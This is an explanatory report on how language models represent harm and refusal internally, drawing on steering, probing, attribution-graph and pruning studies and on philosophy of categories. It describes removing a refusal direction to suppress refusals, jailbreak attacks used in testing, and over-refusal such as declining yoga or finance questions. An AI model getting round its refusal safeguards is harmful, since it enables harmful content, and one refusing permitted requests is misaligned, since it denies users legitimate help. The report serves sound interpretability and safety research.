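# How language models represent broad categories such as harm and refusal

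## What it means for a model to represent a category

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Companies turn these models into chat assistants by training them further to follow instructions and to decline requests that could lead to harm. "Harm" is a broad category that includes malicious software, fraud and hate speech. Researchers who study the internal workings of chat models want to know what, if anything, these different harms have in common inside the model.

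*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes two requests with nearly the same wording. One asks for help coding a virus that deletes files on an infected machine, and the other asks for help coding a tool that backs up files on a machine. Judged by wording alone, the two requests belong together, but a chat model refuses the first and answers the second. It also refuses to write a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman or to explain how to claim someone's tax refund with a stolen ID. Those requests share almost no vocabulary with the virus request and involve quite different victims and injuries. Something must put all three in one class, but it is not obvious what.

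The full list of harms that Park and colleagues used makes the puzzle worse. Its eleven categories include child abuse and malware, but also adult content, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The harmful example for financial advice asks for a plan to move a person's whole savings into one meme stock. Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Examples in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) include questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond a model's abilities and questions that assume the model has a body.

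The claim that a model represents a category can mean three things. The weakest version is that something in the model's internal state differs between members and non-members of the category. A stronger version is that this difference affects what the model writes. The strongest is that the model has formed an abstraction, which is one general representation, drawn from many examples, that also applies to kinds of case not among them. Evidence for the weaker versions does not establish the strongest one, and research tools differ in which of the three they can support.

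### Activations and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a model of moderate size, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to a token's list, first using information from that token and the ones before it, then using the token's own list. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

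Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it matters which token's activation a researcher examines. The virus and backup requests both begin "Walk me through coding a", and their activations are identical at every layer up to that point, because the word that makes one of them harmful comes later. The activation at the last token of the request can reflect the whole request. The chat software then appends a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Most work on harm and refusal uses activations from either the last token of the request or these appended tokens. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making safety training more robust, computes a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the token after it, using the same formula and the same 600 requests for both.

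The formula is the difference in means. Take *n* harmful requests h₁ … hₙ and *m* harmless requests b₁ … bₘ, and write x(p) for the activation of request p at a chosen layer and position. Then

r = (1/n) Σ x(hᵢ) − (1/m) Σ x(bᵢ)

The result is a vector from the harmless average to the harmful average. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind to compute one such vector for each combination of layer and appended token. They kept the one that most changed whether the model refused while least disturbing its other behaviour.

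Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for any two sets of text, and that direction includes every average difference between them. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections built to test safety and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the two averages may differ in topic and tone as well as in harm. Park and colleagues addressed this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same sentence form, with 100 pairs in each set. They also kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Harm and refusal therefore always occur together in the remaining pairs, and the averages alone are not enough to determine which of the two the direction tracks.

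Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for directions that point the same way, through 0 for directions at right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. Joad and colleagues found typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal, which correspond to angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are substantially alike, though far from identical.

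*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) explains that all of a model's raw activations share a large offset from the origin, which makes any two of them look alike unless the researcher first subtracts it. The difference in means largely avoids this problem because an offset common to both averages cancels.

### What probes and steering can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the activation and scores a request as w · x + b, the weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Researchers train it on labeled requests, adjusting the weights until harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. They then test it on requests not used in training. If the probe still sorts them correctly, the activations contain information about the label that can be extracted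 with a weighted sum.

A successful probe is weaker evidence that a model represents a category if a classifier can do nearly as well without the model's activations. Rumbelow gives scores from AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, a detector is trained on 144 short texts, half of which contain the concept, and tested on 72 new ones. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, probes and difference in means both averaged 0.946. A classifier that used only the word counts of each text averaged 0.931. Texts about such concepts tend to use distinctive words, though this may be less true of harm. Even so, a gap of 0.015 is a good reason to compare any successful probe with a word-count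 classifier.

A probe also does not show whether the model uses the information. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction r to the activations x while the model runs, replacing x with x + αr, and observing how the output changes. When Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for three benefits of yoga for physical health, it listed them. When they added the refusal direction, it refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous and should not be attempted without proper guidance.

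This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The model may have come to treat yoga as harmful, or the intervention may have directly triggered a refusal, followed by a stock reason. Park and colleagues try to distinguish these possibilities with two tests. In one, they steer the model and ask whether a harmless request could cause harm. In the other, they give the steered model the request and count refusals. Steering may also put a model into states that no ordinary request would produce. Joad and colleagues use their interventions to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, and do not claim to have established that refusal normally depends on it.

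A model that refused everything would decline every harmful request, so any count of refusals needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Joad and colleagues measure over-refusal as the share of benign requests that the model declines, and they include a set of harmless requests written to look dangerous. Over-refusals are errors at the edge of the category, so their pattern gives some idea of where a model's boundary differs from the one people would draw.

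### What a sparse autoencoder adds

Probes and difference in means both require someone to supply the category in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers usually describe it by the inputs that activate it. A single harm direction might combine several features, some active for every kind of harm and others only for fraud.

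Joad and colleagues apply the method by measuring how often each feature is active on requests that the model rightly refused, then subtracting how often it is active on benign requests that the model answered. For each kind of refusal, they keep the ten features with the largest difference, so they can see which features recur across kinds.

As Rumbelow points out, the method assumes that any activation is the sum of a few features, that a direction is the right form for a feature, and that the number of features can be fixed in advance. The features also do not always match their descriptions. AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of the features in one such autoencoder. When each feature was used to detect the concept in its own description, the average score was only 0.755. Using labelled texts to search all 16,000 or so features for the best detector raised the score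 to 0.911, which is still below the score for word counts. A feature label such as "harmful request" is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained researchers still have to interpret what sparse autoencoders produce. It introduces a tool that turns an activation directly into readable text, though the text sometimes includes plainly false details. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from trying to decompose whole models into interpretable components towards work with more immediate uses in safety.

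### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists disagree about how people represent categories, and their theories supply most of the options for how language models might do so. The oldest theory holds that a category has a definition, a set of features that every member must have and that together suffice for membership. Broad everyday categories fit this theory poorly. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of items in six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons. Each category had twenty items, and no category had more than one attribute shared by all twenty. The weapons, which included guns, knives, words and a screwdriver, were linked by overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein called family resemblance.

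Prototype theory describes a category by a typical case instead of a definition. People agree closely on how typical an item is of a category, and they are quicker to confirm that typical items belong. In the simplest version of the theory, a learner averages the members it has met and assigns a new item to the category with the nearest average. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, warned against inferring this mechanism from the findings. Rosch used "prototypes" to mean the cases people judge to be clearest, and a person who only stored examples and compared new items with them could make the same judgements.

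In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify a new item by its similarity to remembered examples, or exemplars, without using a summary of the category. The evidence that an item belongs to a category is the sum of its similarities to the stored members of that category, divided by the sum of its similarities to everything stored. Its similarity to each exemplar is the product of their similarities on each dimension, which lie between 0 and 1, so one large difference can outweigh many likenesses. For example, a mannequin resembles a human being in most respects, but people don't classify it as one because it is not alive. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* gives the rule a geometric form in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance, s = e^(−d). If distance is the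 sum of the differences on each dimension, this is equivalent to multiplying the similarities on each dimension.

Under the multiplying rule, one close match and one distant match add up to more than two middling ones. Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by one half. An item that differs from one stored example on a single dimension and from another on three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item that differs from both on two dimensions has the same number of mismatches, but its total similarity is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A request involving an unfamiliar kind of harm could therefore count as harmful if it closely resembled a single stored example, even if it lay far from the average of all harms.

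Both theories translate into simple classifiers on activations. An exemplar classifier keeps the activations of all the labelled examples and adds up their similarities to a new request. A prototype classifier with one prototype per class compares the request with the average of each class. Let μ be the average activation of the harmful examples, ν that of the harmless ones, and r = μ − ν. A new request x is nearer to μ than to ν exactly when r · x is greater than r · (μ + ν)/2, so prototype classification is equivalent to sorting requests along the difference-in-means direction r, with the cut-off at the midpoint. A researcher who searches for harm by difference in means has therefore already assumed the prototype form. If the direction sorts requests well, the averages are far enough apart to separate the classes, but the harmful examples could still form a dozen separate clusters with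 none near μ.

Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, argue that prototype and exemplar theories differ technically only in how many points represent a category. They also review objections to each theory. A prototype that averages a category's members discards information about their spread. Watermelons vary in size much more than basketballs, so a sphere halfway between their typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon, but the two averages alone don't show this. Critics of exemplar theory doubt that people store every example they meet, or that a learner that never abstracts would generalise well. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, describe a prototype as the centre of a single probability distribution of fixed shape, and exemplars as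 individual cases that together build up a distribution of any shape. Mixture models fall between the two and give a category several centres. The category of harm, for example, might have one centre for malware, another for hate speech and so on.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a language model represents a category as an average or as a set of stored examples. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of everyday objects and recorded the activations from which it predicted the matching words. Assigning each object to the nearest category average reproduced human categories such as animals and food 90.6% of the time, and an exemplar method did about as well. Rumbelow's method divides activation space into regions, each built around one observed activation. On AxBench, its best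 setting scored 0.937 when the average of a region's members served as the detector, against 0.832 for the single activation at its centre. This comparison does not test exemplar theory, which ordinarily sums over many stored cases rather than using one.

### Four views of harm and refusal

The views in this report differ most clearly on kinds of harm that are absent from the examples. Suppose a researcher finds a direction from requests about malware, hate speech and fraud, then tests it on privacy violations (a held-out category test). One new request, again from Park and colleagues, is for instructions on copying a coworker's private files from a shared PC without their knowledge. Its harmless counterpart is for instructions on backing up one's own files from the same PC.

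If models form one general concept of harm or of refusal from many examples, the request to copy the coworker's files should register about as clearly as the malware requests did, and the backup request should not register at all.

Others take the category to be an open list of separate alternatives that share no common property. New cases that nobody foresaw can be added to the list, a feature philosophers call open texture. On this view, a model should not classify a privacy violation as part of the category unless it resembles something already on the list.

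An intermediate possibility is that the model represents a core common to all or most harms, along with parts specific to each. Accuracy on privacy should then be better than chance but lower than on the kinds of harm that supplied the examples, and the gap should be largest where the specific parts matter most.

The sceptical view is that the direction tracks the wording of the examples rather than harm. If so, the classifier would detect privacy violations only when they were described in familiar terms, and it would flag a harmless request worded like the harmful examples as readily as a harmful one.

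These predictions sometimes overlap. A shared core would produce a middling score on privacy, but so could an open list, if secretly copying files happens to lie close to malware in activation space. The score on the harmless backup request then matters as much as the score on the harmful one, because a classifier that responds to mentions of files and shared computers will flag both.

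## The view that models form one general concept of harm or refusal

If a model has formed one general concept of harm, requests for malware and for hate speech should produce the same internal state, and its refusals of both should depend on that state. Researchers have looked for a concept like this in the model's activations, in the chains of features that lead from a request to a refusal, and in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

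### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues made the simplest version of this claim in 2024. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They selected a single difference-in-means vector in each model, and their method did not distinguish between kinds of harm.

They then added the vector to each model's activations as the model processed 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models rarely refuse such instructions, but they began to when the vector was added, as with the yoga question. The same vector caused refusals whatever the instruction was about.

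Subtracting one average activation from another always gives exactly one vector, so this method could not have found two. Arditi and colleagues found that one vector is enough to change the behaviour, but that vector could still be a blend of several directions. Suppose that fraud requests shift the activations along a direction f, and weapons requests shift them along a direction w at right angles to f. With equal numbers of each, the difference in means is (f + w)/2, and adding it to the activations for a harmless request shifts them by half of f and half of w. A blend fits less well with the other finding, that removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests across the 13 models, because removing a blend would leave part of each direction in place.

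The paper's measurements also limit what we can say the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so every refusal got the same score regardless of its reason. Other researchers have since found several directions in one model that each affect refusal, so the word "single" in the paper's title now looks too strong. The finding that a very simple change to the activations can switch refusal on for almost any topic has held up.

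### A harmful-request feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A direction found by averaging does not show the steps a model takes from the words of a request to a refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Their main tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its features imitate the calculation each layer performs on a token's own list of numbers. This transcoder had 30 million features across all of Haiku's layers. The researchers substituted it for the original calculation, which let them work out, for any one prompt, how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the probability of the next token. They call the resulting map an attribution graph.

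The substitute model does not match Haiku exactly, so the graph also contains error terms, which make up the difference and have no interpretation. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues test by turning groups of features up or down in Haiku itself and observing how its answers change.

In one example, a user asks Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone. No single word in the request is alarming, so the refusal must depend on something the model infers. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the refusal back from the word "I".

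The graph begins with features for words such as "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning", and with features that mark the text as a person's request to an assistant. The chemical features activate a group for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, which activates a group that the researchers labelled "harmful request". This group is also active on many other kinds of harmful request. It activates features for an assistant refusing, and those promote "I" as the first word of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues note that the boundaries between the last few groups are fuzzy. They also found features for an assistant warning a user, which would suit this request, but the refusal features suppress them. The researchers suspect that training pushed Haiku strongly towards a standard apology.

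Only the early part of this chain concerns chemicals. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the graph starts with features for bombs and weapons, continues through features for making a bomb and for requests about dangerous weapons, and then reaches a similar group of features for harmful requests and refusals.

To test how general the pattern was, the researchers used the transcoder's weights to estimate which features tend to influence which others across all prompts. They worked back from a general harmful-request feature and found features for specific categories or instances of harm. They also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, a test set for refusals. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these features were strongly connected to one another.

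The specific and general features also tend to activate on different text. A feature for backdoors in hacking, for example, is mostly active on ordinary writing like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training. The general features are mostly active in conversations between a person and an assistant, which resemble the data used in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Haiku learned many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning combined them into a new general category, "harmful requests".

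They did not observe this during training. Their evidence is that feature sets trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. This is fairly weak evidence about when the model itself acquired those features, because a feature set trained on few conversations is unlikely to include features that are active only in conversations.

In a further experiment, the general features responded strongly to a request for help with a dangerous topic, but not to the topic alone. Haiku had begun to answer a disguised request about a bomb before refusing. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature early in the answer, the harmful-request features became active and Haiku could refuse at once. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

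A preliminary follow-up by Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, complicates this view. They found that Haiku refused a request about a bomb when the user spelled the word as separate letters. The harmful-request features were active, but no feature specific to making a bomb seemed to be. Haiku also refused when the user asked how to *detect* a bomb and spelled the word this way, replying that it did not give advice about creating explosives. It answered the same question when the user spelled the word normally.

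Most of the input to the harmful-request features on the spelled-out prompt came from error terms, so Chen and Lindsey could not identify what activated them. They speculate that the spelling resembles disguised requests that Haiku had learned to refuse. If so, at least one input to these general features has little to do with harm, and "something to refuse" may describe the features better than "harmful request".

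Both sets of results also have a selection problem. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are successes. These examples are good evidence that Haiku has a general harmful-request stage, but poor evidence about how many refusals pass through it.

### How wide is the funnel?

Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether refusal in Haiku is best described as a funnel. In this description, many features for specific harms would feed into a few more general notions of harm or sensitive topics, which would trigger one or more standard forms of refusal. The researchers ask how narrow the funnel gets. If it narrows to a single feature or direction, refusal is a single yes-or-no decision, and the reason for it is lost at that point. If it stays wider, a politically charged request and a request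 for a weapon could still be represented there as different kinds of refusal.

Their own results suggest a bottleneck wider than one direction. The several dozen influential features fall into loose groups by meaning, which they take as a sign of a mechanism "more complicated than a single linear binary classifier". A general concept can have internal divisions, so this finding is compatible with one, but we would not expect it from the simplest reading of the 2024 result.

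*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* provides some evidence from a second model, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It examines three harmless requests written to be close to the border of refusal, about hugging a person, running a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and getting a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three, but for each one the paper identifies features related to the request's topic that have a causal link to refusal. For the laboratory request, one of these was a feature for infectious disease, which could trigger a refusal. Three prompts are too few to establish how common such features are, but the results are consistent with specific features contributing to a shared refusal response.

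A model may keep some distinctions even after it has classed a request as harmful, such as the one between offering an alternative and giving a flat apology. An experiment reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, used multiple-choice questions that followed a statement of harmful intent. One feature stood out when the model withheld the right answer. In ordinary conversations, that feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, a pattern the researchers call "refuse and redirect".

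The funnel also suggests another interpretation of the single direction found in earlier work. Lindsey and colleagues think it may correspond to a general representation of harm, one step before refusal. They caution that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in that work, which would mean researchers need to intervene earlier to prevent it from refusing.

### Weights that support many kinds of harmful answer

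In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether the weights a model needs to write malware are also the ones it needs to write hate speech. They used pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero, mainly on the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

To choose the weights, they began with 412 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer. The loss L for one pair is −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. If w is one weight and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, then

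change in L when w is set to zero ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

A large positive change means that the harmful answer becomes less likely without the weight, so the weight supports that answer. Orgad and colleagues ranked the weights by their average change over the 412 pairs. They made a second ranking from 412 ordinary instructions and answers to find the weights that matter for general ability. Then they pruned the weights near the top of the first ranking but not of the second, which were about five in every million of the model's weights.

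Because pruning might simply make a model refuse more, the researchers tested the pruned models with known methods of bypassing refusal. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates whether an answer complies and how specific and useful it is. In one test, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 for Qwen 14B. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell much less, from 0.68 to 0.64 for Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 for Qwen 14B. Under five other kinds of attack, pruning reduced harmful output by between 32% and more than 99%.

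Orgad and colleagues selected weights using examples of one kind of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another kind, using malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. They excluded examples that belonged to both categories, so a request for malware that steals personal data, for instance, was not used to select weights for a test on privacy. Pruning for any one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful output for all the others, which is the most important result for the view that models form a general concept of harm. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped consistently with each other, and hardly at all with a set chosen for answering trivia questions.

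Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of this. The researchers translated the test requests into nine other languages and added an instruction meant to defeat refusal. Pruning cut the harmfulness score by more than 99% in all three models, although the added instruction was in English.

Three controls address the worry that pruning simply damages the model:

- **Random weights.** The researchers pruned the same number of weights in each part of each layer, with similar sizes but chosen at random. Neither harmful output nor general ability changed.
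- **The next weights in the ranking.** Pruning these instead reduced harmful output, but by less, and the gap was largest under the strongest attack. The ranking therefore matters, though the set has no sharp edge.
- **Factual knowledge.** Using the same method to find and prune the weights behind trivia answers lowered trivia accuracy and harmful output roughly in step. The method does not isolate just any ability.

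Harmful answers depend on a few weights spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depended on five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, but they found no comparably narrow band for harmful answers. In Llama, pruning had to cover a range of half the model's layers to have its full effect, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

### The effect of safety training on these weights

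Orgad and colleagues also argue that safety training produces this arrangement. They call harmful generation more "compressed" when they can remove more of it without much loss of general ability. The table gives the largest percentage reduction in harmful output they achieved while keeping the drop in TriviaQA accuracy to 0.05 or less.

| Model | Pretrained version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
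| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 92.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.1 | 99.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Mistral 7B (chat version without explicit safety training) | 18.3 | 65.5 |

The difference is large for Llama and OLMo but small for the Qwen models, whose pretrained versions were already highly compressed. Those versions also refused or gave cautions in 40% to 48% of cases before any pruning. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of refusal. This would fit their explanation, but it means the Qwen models don't provide a clean comparison of training with no training.

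OLMo is more useful here because its developers have published versions from successive stages of training. With refusal disabled and a larger permitted loss of accuracy (0.10), pruning reduced harmful output by only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The reduction was 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, and 95.6% after reinforcement learning.

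Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first adds a refusal gate and only later separates harmful generation from other abilities. They say that identifying the cause would require a more controlled study, since the stages of OLMo's training differ in more than one way. The separation also seems to depend on model size. Among Qwen chat models, they found none at 1.5 billion weights and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

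### A common path is not necessarily a common concept

Safety training teaches a model to give much the same apology to requests for malware, hate speech and fraud. Inside the model, these requests may have nothing in common except the mechanism that produces the apology, so what they share isn't necessarily a general concept of harm.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a signal of harmfulness that passes from the early layers to the late ones, where a small set of neurons acts as a gate, determining whether the model gives a harmful answer or refuses. The gate would work the same way whether the signal came from one concept or from a dozen unrelated detectors.

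This objection applies most directly to the pruning study by Orgad and colleagues, because Llama could still recognise harm after they removed its harmful-generation weights. When asked, it identified practically every harmful request as harmful, and its explanations of why requests were harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. Any two of the sets of weights for generating harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it shared less than 3.3% of their combined members. Llama therefore recognises harm mostly without the weights they removed. The evidence is mixed on whether recognition has a separable mechanism of its own. When they tried to prune detection in Llama, its general knowledge and coherence also collapsed, but in Qwen 14B they could prune it and leave other abilities largely intact. They tested transfer between kinds of harm for generating harmful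 answers, but not for detecting harm.

The side effects of pruning support the same conclusion. The pruned Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The pruned Qwen models usually answered such questions, but often apologised first. Models learn to refuse some requests for financial advice, such as those about insider trading. The weights therefore seem to be tied to topics where training has taught models to refuse, including harmless questions on those topics. Orgad and colleagues write at one point that the weights "encode a unified concept of harmfulness", but their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models have shared machinery for producing harmful answers. This machinery spans too many layers to be only a final gate.

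The objection also applies to the single refusal direction, but for a different reason. Arditi and colleagues selected that direction for its effect on refusal, so a vector that only made an apology more likely would have scored well whether or not it represented harm.

The objection is weaker against the Haiku study, where the harmful-request features come before the refusal features and receive input from features for particular dangers, so they are not simply part of the apology. But a feature that adds up inputs from chemicals, weapons and hacking will be active whenever any one of them is present, and we would expect a network to implement an open list in the same way. To count as an abstraction in the strong sense, the feature would have to respond to a kind of harm that fine-tuning had never connected to it. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. Their 200 prompts were varied, but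 they came from a standard test of refusal, and Haiku's safety training had probably covered most of the same kinds of request.

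## The view that the category is an open list of alternatives

A model might have only a feature that is active for chemicals, weapons or hacking, rather than a concept of harm. On the open-list view, fraud and malware both count as harmful because each is on a list or resembles something on it, and they need not have anything else in common. Philosophers first developed this view for ordinary words, and their arguments help clarify what evidence from models would support it.

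### Family resemblance and open texture

Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* that no single feature makes all games games. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) illustrates this with four games. The first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3, but no feature belongs to all four. Wittgenstein compared such a category to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs its whole length.

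Fraud, self-harm and privacy violation fit this structure quite well. Fraud takes something from another person without their real consent and leaves them poorer. Self-harm causes an injury, but nobody else's consent is missing. Someone who secretly copies a coworker's private files acts without consent, but if they never use the files, the coworker may lose nothing and never find out. Fraud therefore shares missing consent with the privacy violation and loss or injury with self-harm, while self-harm and the privacy violation share neither feature.

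Wittgenstein also described how such a category grows. People call something new a number because it is related to things they already call numbers. Prien (2004), in *Family Resemblances: A Thesis about the Change of Meaning over Time*, reads this as a theory of language development, in which speakers extend a concept to a newly discovered object when it resembles objects the concept already covers. Prien doubts that Wittgenstein meant it as a philosophical position, because a theory of how language develops is empirical. Whether a language model extends its category of harm in this way is also an empirical question.

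Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture concerns cases that nobody has met yet. He introduced it in 1945 to attack verificationism, the theory that a statement is meaningful only if experience could conclusively verify it. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, Waismann held that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because we cannot imagine them all in advance. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, lists some of Waismann's examples, including a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. If an apparently normal cat grew to an enormous size, our present use of "cat" would not determine whether we should call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

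The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the phrase to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that no vehicle may be taken into the park. The rule clearly excludes cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule had decided to protect peace and quiet from ordinary traffic. They had not thought about toy cars, so they had not decided whether peace and quiet matters more than the child's enjoyment. Someone has to decide that when the case comes up. Legal scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann were describing the same thing.

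An instruction to decline harmful requests also leaves some cases unsettled. Suppose a user asks a chat model to write text messages in the style of their late parent. The people who wrote the training examples may never have considered this request, and to decide whether it is harmful, someone would have to weigh the user's comfort against the risk of prolonging their grief.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The word "cat" might have no settled application to the giant cat, or it might have one that we can't work out. The same doubt affects any test of a model on new kinds of harm, because a researcher who marks the model's answer right or wrong assumes that the category already includes or excludes the case.

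Open texture is also weaker support for an open list than it first appears, because a category can have a common core in every known case and still leave some future cases undecided. Waismann counted "gold" as open-textured even though every gold atom has 79 protons.

### McDowell's shapelessness argument

Fraud, self-harm and privacy violations could all be said to leave a person worse off, but this description of what they share helps only someone who already has the concept of harm, because "worse off" is nearly a synonym for "harmed". John McDowell argued more generally in 1981 that the things an evaluative word covers may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call this property shapelessness.

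McDowell's argument starts from supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in an evaluative respect without also differing in some non-evaluative one. A cruel act must therefore differ in some non-evaluative way from an act that isn't cruel, but it doesn't follow that cruel acts are alike in any non-evaluative way. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's example that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or forget to invite someone to a party, but it is not cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap. Little thinks we cannot say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

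McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluative judgements express attitudes. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists split a word such as "cruel" into a description and an evaluation, and claim that someone could learn the description without sharing the evaluation. If no description picks out the cruel acts, someone who doesn't share the evaluation will not know how to apply the word to new cases.

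Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The weaker one is that the meaning of an evaluative word does not contain a non-evaluative description of what it covers. The stronger one is that no such description exists, even one that people could discover only by investigation. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature. McDowell claimed only that supervenience does not rule it out.

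Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness has little to do with evaluation. It may be impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have struggled to analyse even "horse" and "red" in other terms. If so, a category can be shapeless and still unified. All horses share the property of being horses, whether or not anyone can define "horse" in other words. Similarly, harmful requests could share the property of being harmful even if no list of topics, victims or injuries could replace that description.

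McDowell's argument therefore supports the open-list view less than it seems to. It counts against reducing harm to other terms, but the open-list view also requires that harms share no evaluative property. His argument is consistent with a model that has a single general representation of harm, which no combination of topic detectors could reproduce.

A language model is also a poor match for McDowell's outsider. It has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe acts, call some of them cruel or harmful, and excuse others, so if it sorts new cases well, it has not done so from descriptions alone.

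### The learnability reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to arguments like McDowell's in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They stress how closely moral judgement follows descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong, then learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement.

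Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, as Tsu reports it, is that we learn a word from a limited number of examples, yet can usually apply it to new cases. After seeing enough games, for instance, we can usually tell whether a new activity is a game. They think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and that we have picked it up, even if it is very complex and we can't put it into words. For Wittgenstein's games, they suggest that the common property could be a disjunction, a set of alternatives joined by "or". Each of Tsu's four games has F1 or F2 or F3.

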